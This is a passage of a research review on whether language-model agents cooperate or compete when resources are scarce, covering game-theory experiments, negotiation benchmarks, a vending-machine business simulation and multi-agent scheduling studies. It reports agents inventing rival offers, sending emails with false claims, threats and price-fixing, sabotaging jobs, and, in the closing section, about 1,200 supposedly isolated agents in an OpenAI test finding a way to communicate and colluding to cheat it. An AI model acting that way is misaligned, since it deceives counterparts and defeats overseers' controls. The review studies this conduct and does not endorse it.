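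This gives a clear prediction about scale. Suppose that an agent expects the other to defect, but thinks there is a chance b that the other will cooperate if it does so itself. Cooperating then earns bR + (1 − b)S on average, and defecting earns P. Cooperating is better when

b > (P − S)/(R − S).

With R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 0.5. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 leaves it at 0.5. Giving each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates raises R to 5 and lowers the threshold to 0.2.

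As the formula predicts, multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference to any of the five models Kundu and colleagues tried it with. When they increased only the benefit of cooperation, the similarity at which Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 started cooperating almost always fell from 60 to 80 per cent to between 10 and 30 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 also began cooperating at lower similarity, but it cooperated less again at very high similarity, which the formula doesn't predict. GPT-5.4 mini didn't fit the formula at all, since it defected even at a similarity of 100 per cent.

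With ten samples per decision, the study could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only larger payoffs, whereas Han and colleagues found the biggest changes with smaller ones. The simpler prompt may also matter, because it gave agents one stated goal and no persona to weigh against it.

### The collective-risk dilemma

In these tests, behaviour should stay the same as the stakes change. In the collective-risk dilemma, higher stakes do change the best choice, so the game can test whether agents adjust. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) ran this test with groups of six players, each starting with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, the players lose whatever they have left with probability p.

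If everyone contributes an equal share, each keeps 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) units on average. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when p is below one half and exactly 120 units when p is above one half.

A selfish player can have the same reason to contribute. If the other five contribute 20 each, the sixth can contribute 20 and keep 20 for certain, or contribute nothing and keep 40(1 − p) on average. If agents contribute more as the risk rises, that would therefore show that they respond to the stakes, but not that they are generous.

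The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna and the same Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok models as in the payoff-scaling study. For each model, they ran ten games at each of eleven levels of risk, with all six players using that model. The table gives the average number of units each player contributed over a whole game.

| Risk | Best for the group | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
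| 0% | 0 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| 10% | 0 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 31.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 18.9 | 28.6 |
| 30% | 0 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.4 | 33.3 |
| 40% | 0 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.3 | 34.7 |
| 50% | 0 or 20 | 21.1 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 33.6 |
| 60% | 20 | 21.6 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 18.1 | 34.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 20.6 | 20.0 | 19.7 | 18.5 | 34.2 |
| 80% | 20 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 38.8 |
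| 90% | 20 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.4 | 38.2 |
| 100% | 20 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 | 39.9 |

Raising the risk from 10 per cent to certainty changed the contributions of every model except Grok by less than one unit. Grok contributed more as the risk rose, but this increase did not recur when the researchers reran the same prompt at three of the risk levels. By contrast, in the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

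### Habit or caution?

An agent that contributes the same amount at every risk level above zero may still be taking the stakes into account. If it strongly dislikes risk, it might pay 20 units even to remove a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. Risk aversion can't explain paying at zero risk, where the money protects nobody, but every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about as much as usual.

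Huynh and colleagues found further evidence of a fixed habit by pairing each model with five scripted players that never contributed. Within six or seven rounds, the target was out of reach whatever the agent did. Qwen still contributed another 12.1 units on average after that point, and Grok another 11.1. Claude, Gemini and GPT contributed almost nothing more, so their contributions did depend on whether the target could still be reached. The prompt listed past contributions without adding them up, so poor arithmetic may explain some of the waste.

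The prompt partly explains why agents contributed even at zero risk. The original version called the pool a "climate account", said the group "must" reach the target, and never told agents their goal. Making the language neutral changed little. When the researchers also told agents that only their own final cash mattered, contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude, 1.4 for Gemini and 4.8 for Qwen, but Grok still contributed 36.7.

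With this goal, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 7.7 units when the risk was 10 per cent and 20.1 when it was 90 per cent. It was the only model to move from a small contribution to the full share as the risk grew. Claude and Gemini returned to about 20 units whenever there was any risk. At least one model was therefore sensitive to stakes, which the original prompt had not revealed.

A test at a single level of risk can mislead, as Qwen's last round shows. Qwen agents paid 2 units in nearly every round until the tenth, when 95 per cent of them paid nothing. By then the pool usually stood at 108, and each agent had 22 units left. If the other five each paid 2 more, the sixth could pay 2 and keep 20 for certain, or pay nothing and risk losing all 22. At a risk of 90 per cent, paying nothing would leave it with 2.2 units on average. Qwen skipped the last payment at every level of risk, including zero,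 and did so just as often when its payment wasn't needed, so its behaviour followed the round number rather than the danger. Someone who tested only at 90 per cent might instead conclude that Qwen abandons its partners when the most is at stake.

### Is a number in a prompt a stake?

The agents in these experiments had nothing to lose outside the text. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) argue that this makes such tests a poor guide to cooperation. A language model learns to predict writing about people whose interests conflict, but it doesn't gain or lose anything from what happens to them. In their view, a payoff in a prompt counts as a stake only if it persists and limits what the agent can do later.

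Simulations in which an agent dies when its energy runs out meet this standard. The payoff-scaling games don't, because a penalty in one round never restricts an agent's choice in the next. The collective-risk game doesn't either, because 40 units are enough to contribute the maximum in all ten rounds.

In November 2026, Downes and colleagues reported an experiment with 540 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock for eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units at a time. In the "stated" condition, the materials went to the agent's region and did not carry over. In the "persistent" condition, they went into a reserve that began at 50 units and lost 20 every period, and the software permanently removed any agent whose reserve reached zero. To last all eight periods, an agent had to request an average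 of at least (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units per period. In a third condition, agents received the scenario without being told what happened to the materials.

After the game, the surviving agents said how much they would request at each of ten levels of use by the others. When the others took little, Llama's agents asked for at least 30 units in the stated condition and about 18 in the persistent one. Nova's agents asked for 8.8 fewer units in the persistent condition than in the stated one, and Claude's answers did not change. During play, however, Claude's agents raised their requests in the final period by 17.7 units above their mid-game average in the stated condition, but by only 6.0 in the persistent one.

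So lasting consequences mostly made agents take less. In one exception, the share of Nova agents that would cut back as others took more fell from 95 to 51 per cent in the persistent condition.

None of this measures cooperation, because the software granted every request in full and the stock could never collapse, so no agent could help or harm another. Downes and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, but their experiment also lacks a control in which agents track the same reserve without facing removal. Llama's answer of about 18 units is a little above the 13.75 needed to survive, so without that control, it could simply be the solution to the extra arithmetic in the prompt.

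The agents were also poor at surviving. Between 22 and 32 per cent of those with a reserve ran out, though they could have requested more without harming anyone. The 13 Claude agents that failed had requested an average of 13.4 units a period, just short of what they needed. Downes and colleagues suggest that agents followed the cooperative story in the prompt instead of the payoffs. That would fit with agents contributing at zero risk in the collective-risk game, but a failure to plan ahead would also explain the shortfall.

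One reply to their objection is that selfish behaviour can't require large or lasting stakes, because people free-ride in laboratory games over trivial sums. Downes and colleagues answer that people come to these games with interests formed over a lifetime of competing for resources and protecting their reputations, and that even a small payment appeals to those interests.

Downes and colleagues' answer is plausible, but it weakens their test, because adding a reserve to the prompt can't create stakes if stakes come from the participant's history and not from the task. They accept that they tested how agents respond to lasting consequences, not whether the agents have interests, and they propose training agents on the consequences of their choices as a more direct test.

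Their objection is therefore stronger against claims about what agents want than against predictions of what agents will do. Like an agent in a game, an agent managing a real budget reads its balance as text, and a loss doesn't normally retrain its model. But overspending today can leave it with less to spend tomorrow, and multiplying the payoffs in a short game doesn't reproduce that effect.

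## Does shortage change how agents bargain and trade?

Agents that trade can respond to a shortage by charging more, refusing to deal, or misleading each other about what they have. Most studies of language model negotiators measure how well they bargain. Few experiments vary scarcity as a controlled factor, and those that do provide little evidence about today's best models.

### What negotiation benchmarks measure

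Suppose a case of drinks costs a supplier $40 to provide, and a shop can resell it for $60. Any price in between leaves both better off, and the $20 difference is called the surplus. At $52, the supplier gets $12 of the surplus and the shop gets $8. If talks fail, each side gets its fallback, the best it can do elsewhere.

Benchmarks mostly report three things:

- **Deal rate** is the share of negotiations that end in agreement when some price would suit both sides.
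- **Surplus share** is the fraction of the surplus an agent captures, counting a failed negotiation as zero.
- **Honesty about alternatives** covers matters such as whether an agent invents a rival offer.

The first two are linked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, express an agent's surplus share as its deal rate multiplied by its average share in the deals it makes. They also count the deals that agents accept when no price could suit both sides. A careful agent should never accept such a deal.

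None of this measures cooperation directly. A supplier that settles for $2 of the $20 may be generous or just bad at bargaining. A deal can also fail without ill will. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) cites a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. Under this theorem, no voluntary system that rewards honesty can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens when neither side knows the other's limit.

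### How scarcity enters a deal

Shortage can worsen a party's fallback or shrink the surplus. The table shows both changes for the shop and its supplier, assuming they always split the surplus equally.

| Situation | Supplier's lowest price | Shop's highest price | Surplus | Agreed price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second supplier offers the case at $46 | $40 | $46 | $6 | $43 |
| The second supplier sells out | $40 | $60 | $20 | $50 |
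| The first supplier's cost also rises to $56 | $56 | $60 | $4 | $58 |

When the second supplier sells out, the shop pays $7 more, although neither side has become greedier. The surplus from this deal grows because the shop has no other supplier, but the shop's own gain falls from $17 to $10. When costs also rise, only $4 is left to share. A supplier that requires a profit of at least $5 would trade in the first two situations and refuse in the third, without changing its policy.

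Shortage can also turn a true statement into a lie. A shop that always says it has another offer at $46 is telling the truth in the first situation and lying in the second, where it saves $7 if the supplier believes the claim. A test of honesty would miss this if every agent in it had a real alternative.

### What the standard benchmarks leave out

In TERMS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 13 models each conducted 1,800 price negotiations with a program whose limits and rules the researchers knew. Twelve closed at least 95 per cent of the feasible deals, but their shares of the surplus ranged from 52 to 69 per cent. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9 per cent and had the lowest share of the twelve, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent and had the highest. The thirteenth, GPT-4o mini, closed about half and captured 19 per cent of the surplus.

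In these tests, the agent negotiates with a program, and each side always gets nothing if they fail to agree. One group of negotiations increases the time pressure on the program but not on the agent. An agent that takes 69 per cent of the surplus deprives no person of anything, and a larger share earns a better score on the benchmark.

An extension of TERMS-Bench comes closer to testing the effect of shortage. Agents trade over several periods, pay running costs, and go bankrupt if their cash runs out. Five of seven models survived every session, while Grok 4.20 went bankrupt in a quarter of its sessions and GPT-4o mini in half. But the results are cash balances and survival rates, which can't show whether an agent becomes less honest when it is close to bankruptcy.

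Research suggests that bargaining can reward dishonesty even without a shortage. In *PieArena* (2026), a set of realistic negotiation exercises, agents that lied more than the other side captured slightly more of the surplus. One extra lie per message was associated with a gain of 3.2 percentage points. *Used Car Salesbots?* found that training models for bargaining gains made them stronger but less honest negotiators. Training buyer and seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and left the two sides with less in total than before.

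Models also bargain differently from one another when there is plenty to share. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), sellers using OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times their cost, while those using other models opened at about twice theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sellers kept 73 per cent of the surplus but had the lowest deal rate, at 92 per cent. Hard bargaining during a shortage is therefore weak evidence that the shortage caused it, unless the same model has also been tested without one.

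### Varying the surplus and the fallback

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) varied the surplus from 10 to 90 units. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each model bargained against a copy of itself. Sellers gained more than buyers when the surplus was small, and buyers gained more when it was large. The switch came at about 50 units for Claude and 65 for Gemini.

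Sellers may get a larger share of the surplus when it is small just because they price as they always do. A seller that always aims for 25 units above its cost would get 83 per cent of a surplus of 30 but only 42 per cent of a surplus of 60. In a related experiment, Ríos and colleagues found that sellers with different costs often opened at the same round numbers, such as 50, and that the opening price strongly predicted the final one.

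*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead varied the alternatives each side had if the deal fell through. A seller would accept no less than $225,000 for a house, and a buyer could pay no more than $235,000. In six versions of the story, one or both sides had either a strong position (good alternatives and no hurry) or a weak one (poor alternatives and pressure to close).

The four small OpenAI models tested mostly ignored these differences in bargaining position. With details about the house in the prompt, GPT-4o mini's typical price was $225,000 in all six versions. Buyers using o4-mini typically paid their maximum of $235,000 when they were in a strong position, and $225,000 when both sides were weak. This may be partly because only the story changed. The buyer's and seller's price limits stayed the same, so a buyer with several other houses to choose from could still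 pay $235,000 without breaking any rule.

In the standard version, where neither side had an advantage, o4-mini invented alternatives in 7 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 nano in 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for people. Shah and colleagues found more of this bluffing when they left out the details about the house, but they didn't establish whether a worse fallback has the same effect.

### An early auction for water

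An older experiment, the Water Allocation Challenge in *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023), varied the supply itself. Five GPT-4 agents play residents of a town in drought. Each resident needs between 8 and 12 units of water a day, which adds up to 50 for the group, and has a daily salary to spend on it. Every day they submit sealed bids, and the water goes to the highest bidders until too little is left to meet anyone's need. A resident loses 1 health point on the first day without water, 2 on the second, and so on, and dies when no points are left.

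The researchers drew the daily water supply from a range of 10 to 20 units, 15 to 25, or 20 to 30, and ran each setting ten times, both with and without personalities for the agents. When water was scarcer, the lowest winning bids were higher and fewer agents survived.

Alympics varied how scarce water was, but no setting had enough for everyone. Average demand started at 3.3, 2.5 or 2 times the supply. Any agent trying to stay alive would also bid more when water was scarcer. Because each further day without water harms health more than the last, the residents could have gained by taking turns, but the auction gave them no chance to discuss this. The experiment is mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that agents' bids respond to supply.

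### A freight market with too few partners

The most systematic recent experiment on scarcity in bargaining is a tournament by de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, published in November 2026. Shippers have goods to move, and carriers have trucks. Nine negotiating programs compete on each side, none of them a language model:

- two follow fixed rules for making concessions;
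- one samples guesses about the other side's limit and searches for the best offer;
- two calculate the offer with the highest expected value;
- two imitate the offers of one of those calculating programs;
- two learned by reinforcement, one against a single opponent at a time and the other with rivals present.

Every shipper negotiates with every carrier simultaneously over 12 turns. Software then matches each shipper with at most one carrier, assuming that shippers prefer the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest. A carrier can therefore agree on a price with a shipper and still lose the job to a cheaper rival.

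The balanced market has nine programs on each side. To create scarcity, the researchers removed two programs from one side, repeating this for all 36 possible pairs. With nine carriers and seven shippers, the ratio of demand to supply is 1.29. The table shows how often six of the carrier programs found a partner and their average margin over the usual price for the route, counting the margin as zero when they found none.

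| Carrier program | Balanced | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner, trained without rivals | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Search | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| Better of the two imitators | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Simpler of the two calculators | 79%, $80 | 87%, $79 | 76%, $75 |
| Reinforcement learner, trained with rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
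| Simpler of the two rule-followers | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

No program did best in every market. Among carriers in the balanced market, the better imitator, the learner trained without rivals and both calculating programs were statistically tied. When carriers were scarce, the learner trained without rivals beat all eight other programs. But when shippers were scarce, it found a partner only 16 per cent of the time, and the simpler calculating program had the highest average margin. Among shippers competing for too few carriers, no program did significantly better than any other.

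The programs didn't learn during the tournament and couldn't see how their rivals were bargaining, so the fall from 62 to 16 per cent probably doesn't reflect a change in behaviour. Dividing the average margin by the share of jobs won gives about $255 per job when shippers were scarce, compared with $146 in the balanced market. This suggests that the program kept demanding high prices while most shippers chose cheaper carriers.

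The tournament therefore tests skill under competition. No program could give something up to help another or preserve anything they shared. The learner trained with rivals did seem generous when it acted as a shipper. Its opening offers were about 94 per cent of the most it could pay, and carriers accepted at once. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace this to a flaw in its training, which gave it no information about how its other negotiations were going.

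They also tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, but in a separate market with a fixed number of participants, so the results can't show how scarcity affects language models. The models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs they faced and won none. DeepSeek-R1 70B found a partner only 2.5 per cent of the time because its replies usually took longer than the 90-second limit, though someone who saw only its deal rate might have thought it was refusing to trade.

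### Misleading emails between competing businesses

The best evidence on honesty comes from a business simulation that was not designed to test scarcity. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, August 2026) analyses 2,583 emails from the simulation, Vending-Bench Arena, which is run by Andon Labs. In each of 20 runs, agents (usually four) operate competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and drops out after failing to pay it for ten consecutive days. Agents buy stock from outside suppliers, set prices, email one another, and can transfer money or goods. They are instructed to run the business profitably, and their instructions don't mention honesty.

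Li and colleagues labelled the emails in three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each email with the models' names hidden and sorted it into a category. Threats, price-fixing, manipulation and false claims counted as "misaligned".
2. A model extracted factual claims from the email, and ordinary code checked them against the simulator's records. A materially false claim made an email misaligned even if the first stage had passed it.
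3. A model read a summary of the sender's reasoning for signs of intent.

They classed 12.6 per cent of emails as misaligned, and about two thirds of those contained false claims. In the 131 emails with false claims and available reasoning, the main judge found no clear intent to deceive. Agents made 137 false claims about payments, and in 73 per cent of these cases they had looked at the relevant bank records within the previous day. The reasoning behind 69 emails that had passed the first two stages did show knowing misrepresentation.

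The label doesn't measure a lack of cooperation either, because agents that fix prices are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense.

Emails were more likely to be misaligned when the sender's stock was in the lowest quarter for that run (odds ratio 1.58, 95 per cent interval 1.09 to 2.29). If 10 per cent of the other emails were misaligned, this ratio would mean that about 15 per cent of emails from agents running low were misaligned, with an interval from 11 to 20 per cent.

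The link weakened when Li and colleagues repeated the labelling with other models as judges.

| Who labelled the email as misaligned | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.09 to 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.36 | 0.94 to 1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.31 | 0.90 to 1.92 |
| All three | 1.10 | 0.71 to 1.70 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no link, and the last three intervals include it. They also include 1.58, so these results don't refute the original finding. That finding remained statistically significant when two of the three judges had to agree.

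Breaking the results down by type helps explain the disagreement. Low stock had almost no link with false claims (1.07) or with collusion and threats (0.86), but a strong one with manipulation (8.61, with an interval from 2.60 to 39.15). The interval is wide because fewer than 50 emails were classed as manipulation. This category also depends the most on a judge's interpretation. It includes creating artificial urgency, and a judge could mistake the real urgency of an agent with empty shelves for manipulation.

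Li and colleagues suggest that agents may mislead others to obtain goods, or may check fewer facts when busy. The breakdown fits the first explanation better because carelessness should mainly produce false claims, but the researchers present the breakdown as exploratory.

Even a firm association would not show that shortage caused the misaligned emails, because stock levels were not assigned but depended on what the agents and their competitors had done earlier. Comparing each agent only with itself gives a similar odds ratio of 1.51, so the link isn't just due to agents that manage stock poorly also sending more misaligned emails. But other things also change over the year. When a competitor had recently sent an agent a misaligned email, the odds that the agent's next email to that competitor was misaligned were 1.65 times as high. An agent that was cheated over a delivery might run out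 of stock and also retaliate, without the shortage causing the retaliation. Removing stock from randomly chosen agents would separate the effect of shortage from that of retaliation.

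## Does the pattern appear in long-running work?

In most of the experiments so far, dealing with other agents was the whole task. An agent at work usually has another task, such as writing a program, and deals with other agents only because they all need the same machine, budget or files. It may also meet them again, so a favour or a broken promise can affect later dealings. The vending-machine simulation had these features, but its agents' shortages came partly from their own earlier choices.

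### Coding agents that share one machine

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026) gave five coding agents up to four tasks in a row and a single machine to share. In each task, an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read. It can learn what the program does only by running it, and the machine serves one agent at a time.

Each agent has 25 minutes per task, including time spent waiting in the queue. If all five are always running something or waiting, they average 5 minutes of machine time each. They divide it in repeated negotiations:

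1. Each agent that wants the machine asks for a place in the queue and a length of time, and bids some of its 1,000 credits.
2. The agents give their reasons and can send one another private messages.
3. Each agent votes on the order, and a scheduler combines the votes.

The instructions make bids the main basis for deciding who goes first. Kumar and colleagues wanted to know whether agents would add "emergent institutions", meaning self-devised rules or commitments that shape later decisions, and some did. One agent proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the established rule. Pairs of agents agreed to take turns for the rest of a task. Some agents gave up a better place to keep an earlier promise, and one explained that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment".

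Three language models labelled the negotiations. The table shows the share of rounds in the first task that contained each behaviour.

| Model | Trading favours | Forming coalitions | Protecting a reputation | Shutting others out | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 10% | 3% | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | 6% | 0% | 26% |
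| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 1% | 6% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The top four models formed lasting relationships, while the older or smaller ones mostly relied on standard scheduling rules. One such rule, letting the shortest job go first, reduces the average wait, so it can help the group even when agents have no relationship with each other. More reasoning did not lead GPT-5.6 Luna to trade favours or form coalitions.

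GLM-5.3's agents completely stopped trading favours, forming coalitions and protecting their reputations when they remembered nothing from one round to the next. This is partly because an agent can't keep a promise it has forgotten. The repeated prisoner's dilemma also predicts this behaviour for selfish players, who have no reason to do a favour that nobody will remember. Some agents said they did favours to get something in return. One accepted a later slot to "bank the goodwill" for a time when it would need the machine more. The favours are therefore better evidence of reciprocity than of generosity.

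It is also unclear whether these arrangements changed who got the machine. With five agents, each would finish first in 20 per cent of rounds under an even split. In one set of runs, the most successful agent finished first in 25 per cent of rounds with GLM-5.3 and 28 per cent with Kimi K3. The figure was 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna, which formed no such relationships. Kumar and colleagues have not established whether the institutions help or harm the group. They note that taking turns to win resembles bid rotation, a form of collusion in human auctions.

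*SCARCE* shows that agents can build cooperation while a resource is short, but it can't show how the shortage affected their behaviour, because every run had five agents and one machine. Runs with two or three machines would have provided a comparison in which agents still had to negotiate but had less reason to compete.

### When time and credits run low

Kumar and colleagues varied how much time and credit agents had. They also found that relationships formed early in a run often gave way to competitive bidding. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits for GLM-5.3, from 300 to 875 for Kimi K3, and from 750 to 1,000 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

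Growing selfishness is only one possible reason for the rise in bids. After each task, agents write a report on what worked, and these reports encourage them to drop any strategy that didn't complete the task. No model completed a program in the first task, so even a helpful agreement could look like a failure. Bids also didn't rise consistently. In a separate comparison, GLM-5.3's average bid fell between the first and fourth tasks when every agent had the same number of credits, but rose when one agent had 500 more than the others.

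The richer agent won more often when it had more credits left, so the extra money didn't make it generous. With GLM-5.3, it won 45 per cent of the rounds it entered while it had more than two thirds of its credits, and 11 per cent once it had less than a third. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 84 and 53 per cent. Since the credits were for bidding, the richer agent had little reason to save them beyond the current task.

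In another test, the agents had different deadlines, from 10 to 25 minutes. The table shows GLM-5.3's average bids.

| Task | Agents short of time | Agents with more time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 46 |
| Second | 131 | 39 |
| Third | 70 | 225 |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 |

Kumar and colleagues suggest that hurried agents first bid more for early slots, then learned to give up slots when they couldn't finish anyway. Some messages fit this explanation, including one from an agent that bid nothing for a slot it had no time to use. But only the third task's averages fit it well. In the fourth, hurried agents bid more than twice as much as in the first. Giving up a slot isn't necessarily generous either, because an agent that can't use it loses nothing.

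### Agents that pay for their own thinking

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, in *The Energy Society* (July 2026), did vary the supply of work. Their simulation has five agents, each using a different small model with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Agents spend energy on every token, or piece of text, that they generate, including their reasoning. The cost is

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens therefore cost a model with 4 billion parameters 30 units, and one with 9 billion 45. An agent that runs out of energy stops, and only a donation from another agent can restart it.

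On each of 30 simulated days, the agents recommend actions to one another, then each chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions that are worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. Each agent's goal is to maximise its own energy in one version and the group's total in the other.

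Hansen and colleagues then cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a day. The table shows how many days each agent stayed active, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Own energy, 12 jobs | Own energy, 6 jobs | Group energy, 12 jobs | Group energy, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
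| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

Taken together, the two larger models stayed active for fewer days when there were fewer jobs, although Qwen3.5-9B lasted slightly longer in the selfish version. The smaller models stayed active. With the group goal, two of them became more efficient. Nemotron's earnings per unit spent rose from 0.91 to 1.27, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 0.86 to 1.28. Both spent less energy choosing what to do, attempted more hard jobs, and solved a larger share of them. A shorter list may be easier to choose from, in which case cutting the jobs both reduced income and made the decision easier.

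Agents with the group goal kept donating when jobs were scarce. Donations made up an average of 11 per cent of their actions with 12 jobs and 12 per cent with 6. Gemma's share fell from 29 to 24 per cent, while the shares of Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B rose. With the selfish goal, no agents donated at either level. The instructions therefore affected donations much more than the number of jobs did.

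But six jobs were still enough for five agents that could each attempt one a day. The ratio of demand to supply rose from 0.42 to 0.83, still below the point where scarcity begins. Only the best jobs, the hard ones, were scarce. The original version had four of them and the reduced version had two. Conditions were also difficult before the reduction, since both larger models ran out of energy in every run even with 12 jobs.

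When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra energy use for larger models, every agent had enough energy to stay active, and none donated, even with the group goal. Agents donated mainly to restart others that had stopped. They gave more under pressure because others needed more, so the increase in donations doesn't show that hardship made them kinder.

The donations also served the group poorly, because the agents were willing to make sacrifices but bad at judging when a sacrifice would help. Over five runs with 12 jobs, the two larger models received 59 donations, and no other agent received more than 3. Yet Qwen3.5-9B earned back only 0.36 units for each unit it spent, so reviving it usually reduced the total that the agents had to maximise. Some donors ran out of energy themselves.

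Hansen and colleagues also offered agents a cheap way to make a job worthless to everyone. One agent in the selfish version used it four times, and the others never did. But sabotage used up a turn the agent could have spent trying to earn. Agents with the selfish goal more often recommended the same job to several others while choosing a different one for themselves, which could leave the others to split a single reward. All the models were small, and results varied widely between runs.

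Agents not told to help the group may be more sensitive to shortage. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, such agents stopped doing favours when they had very few turns, but did them again once the researchers told them to help.

### Asking for more than a server can supply

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents produce images, text, video, code and speech on one server. The server can supply 20 teraflops, a measure of computing speed, in each of five rounds. Each agent asks for between 2 and 8, and does better work the more it gets. If the requests add up to 20 or less, every agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise the server reduces each request:

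amount received = request × (20 ÷ total requests)².

The square makes an overload wasteful. If all five agents ask for 4, each gets 4, but if they all ask for 8, each gets 2 and half the server's capacity goes unused. The formula also rewards an agent for asking for more, as the table shows for a choice between 4 and 8.

| The agent asks for | It gets, if the others ask for 4 each | It gets, if the others ask for 8 each |
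|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, asking for 8 gives an agent the most computing power whatever the others do, but all five are better off if they all ask for 4.

The agents in this experiment had two goals, doing good work and avoiding an overload. Huang and colleagues tested prompts that put the agent's own work first, put the server first, or set no priority. The server lost capacity to overloads under all three prompts, even though the agents saw the results after every round. The losses were largest when the agents' own work came first. Some agents kept their requests high and relied on others to cut back.

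Selfishness is a natural explanation for the overuse when agents put their own work first. It explains less when their main goal is to avoid an overload, because five requests of 4 would have prevented one. The agents had no way to agree on shares, and an equal split may have been less obvious for tasks as different as text and video. The server's capacity never changed, so the experiment shows that agents overused a limited resource but not how they would have behaved with a larger one.

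In another of their experiments, a shortage led one agent to help another in a way that disadvantaged a third. Three agents, A, B and C, each needed a machine for a 6-hour stage and then a 4-hour stage. Only 20 hours were available at a price they could afford, so at most two could finish. An agent that had just completed a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A used this option after its first stage, each time moving C ahead of B, which had been next in line. In some runs, A described C as an ally.

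When the option was free, A and C tended to promote each other until they had used all 20 hours, and B never finished. Huang and colleagues count this as a failure in which two agents monopolise the machine. The alliance was unfair to B, but it completed as many jobs as the 20 hours allowed. If nobody had used the option, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours, leaving too little time for any agent to complete its second. When using the option cost $80, the alliance ended early and only A finished.

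### Agents that gave up their own chances

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence in the other direction. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and many worked together to cheat the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published that August by METR, a research organisation that studies risks from AI, reports that some agents joined experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would produce information for the "collective".

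In November, i24NEWS's *AI Agents Are Learning To Work Together* (2026) described one of METR's cases, in which an agent at first doubted that it was worth giving up its remaining running time. Other agents repeatedly urged it on, and it eventually carried out an experiment that would effectively end its run.

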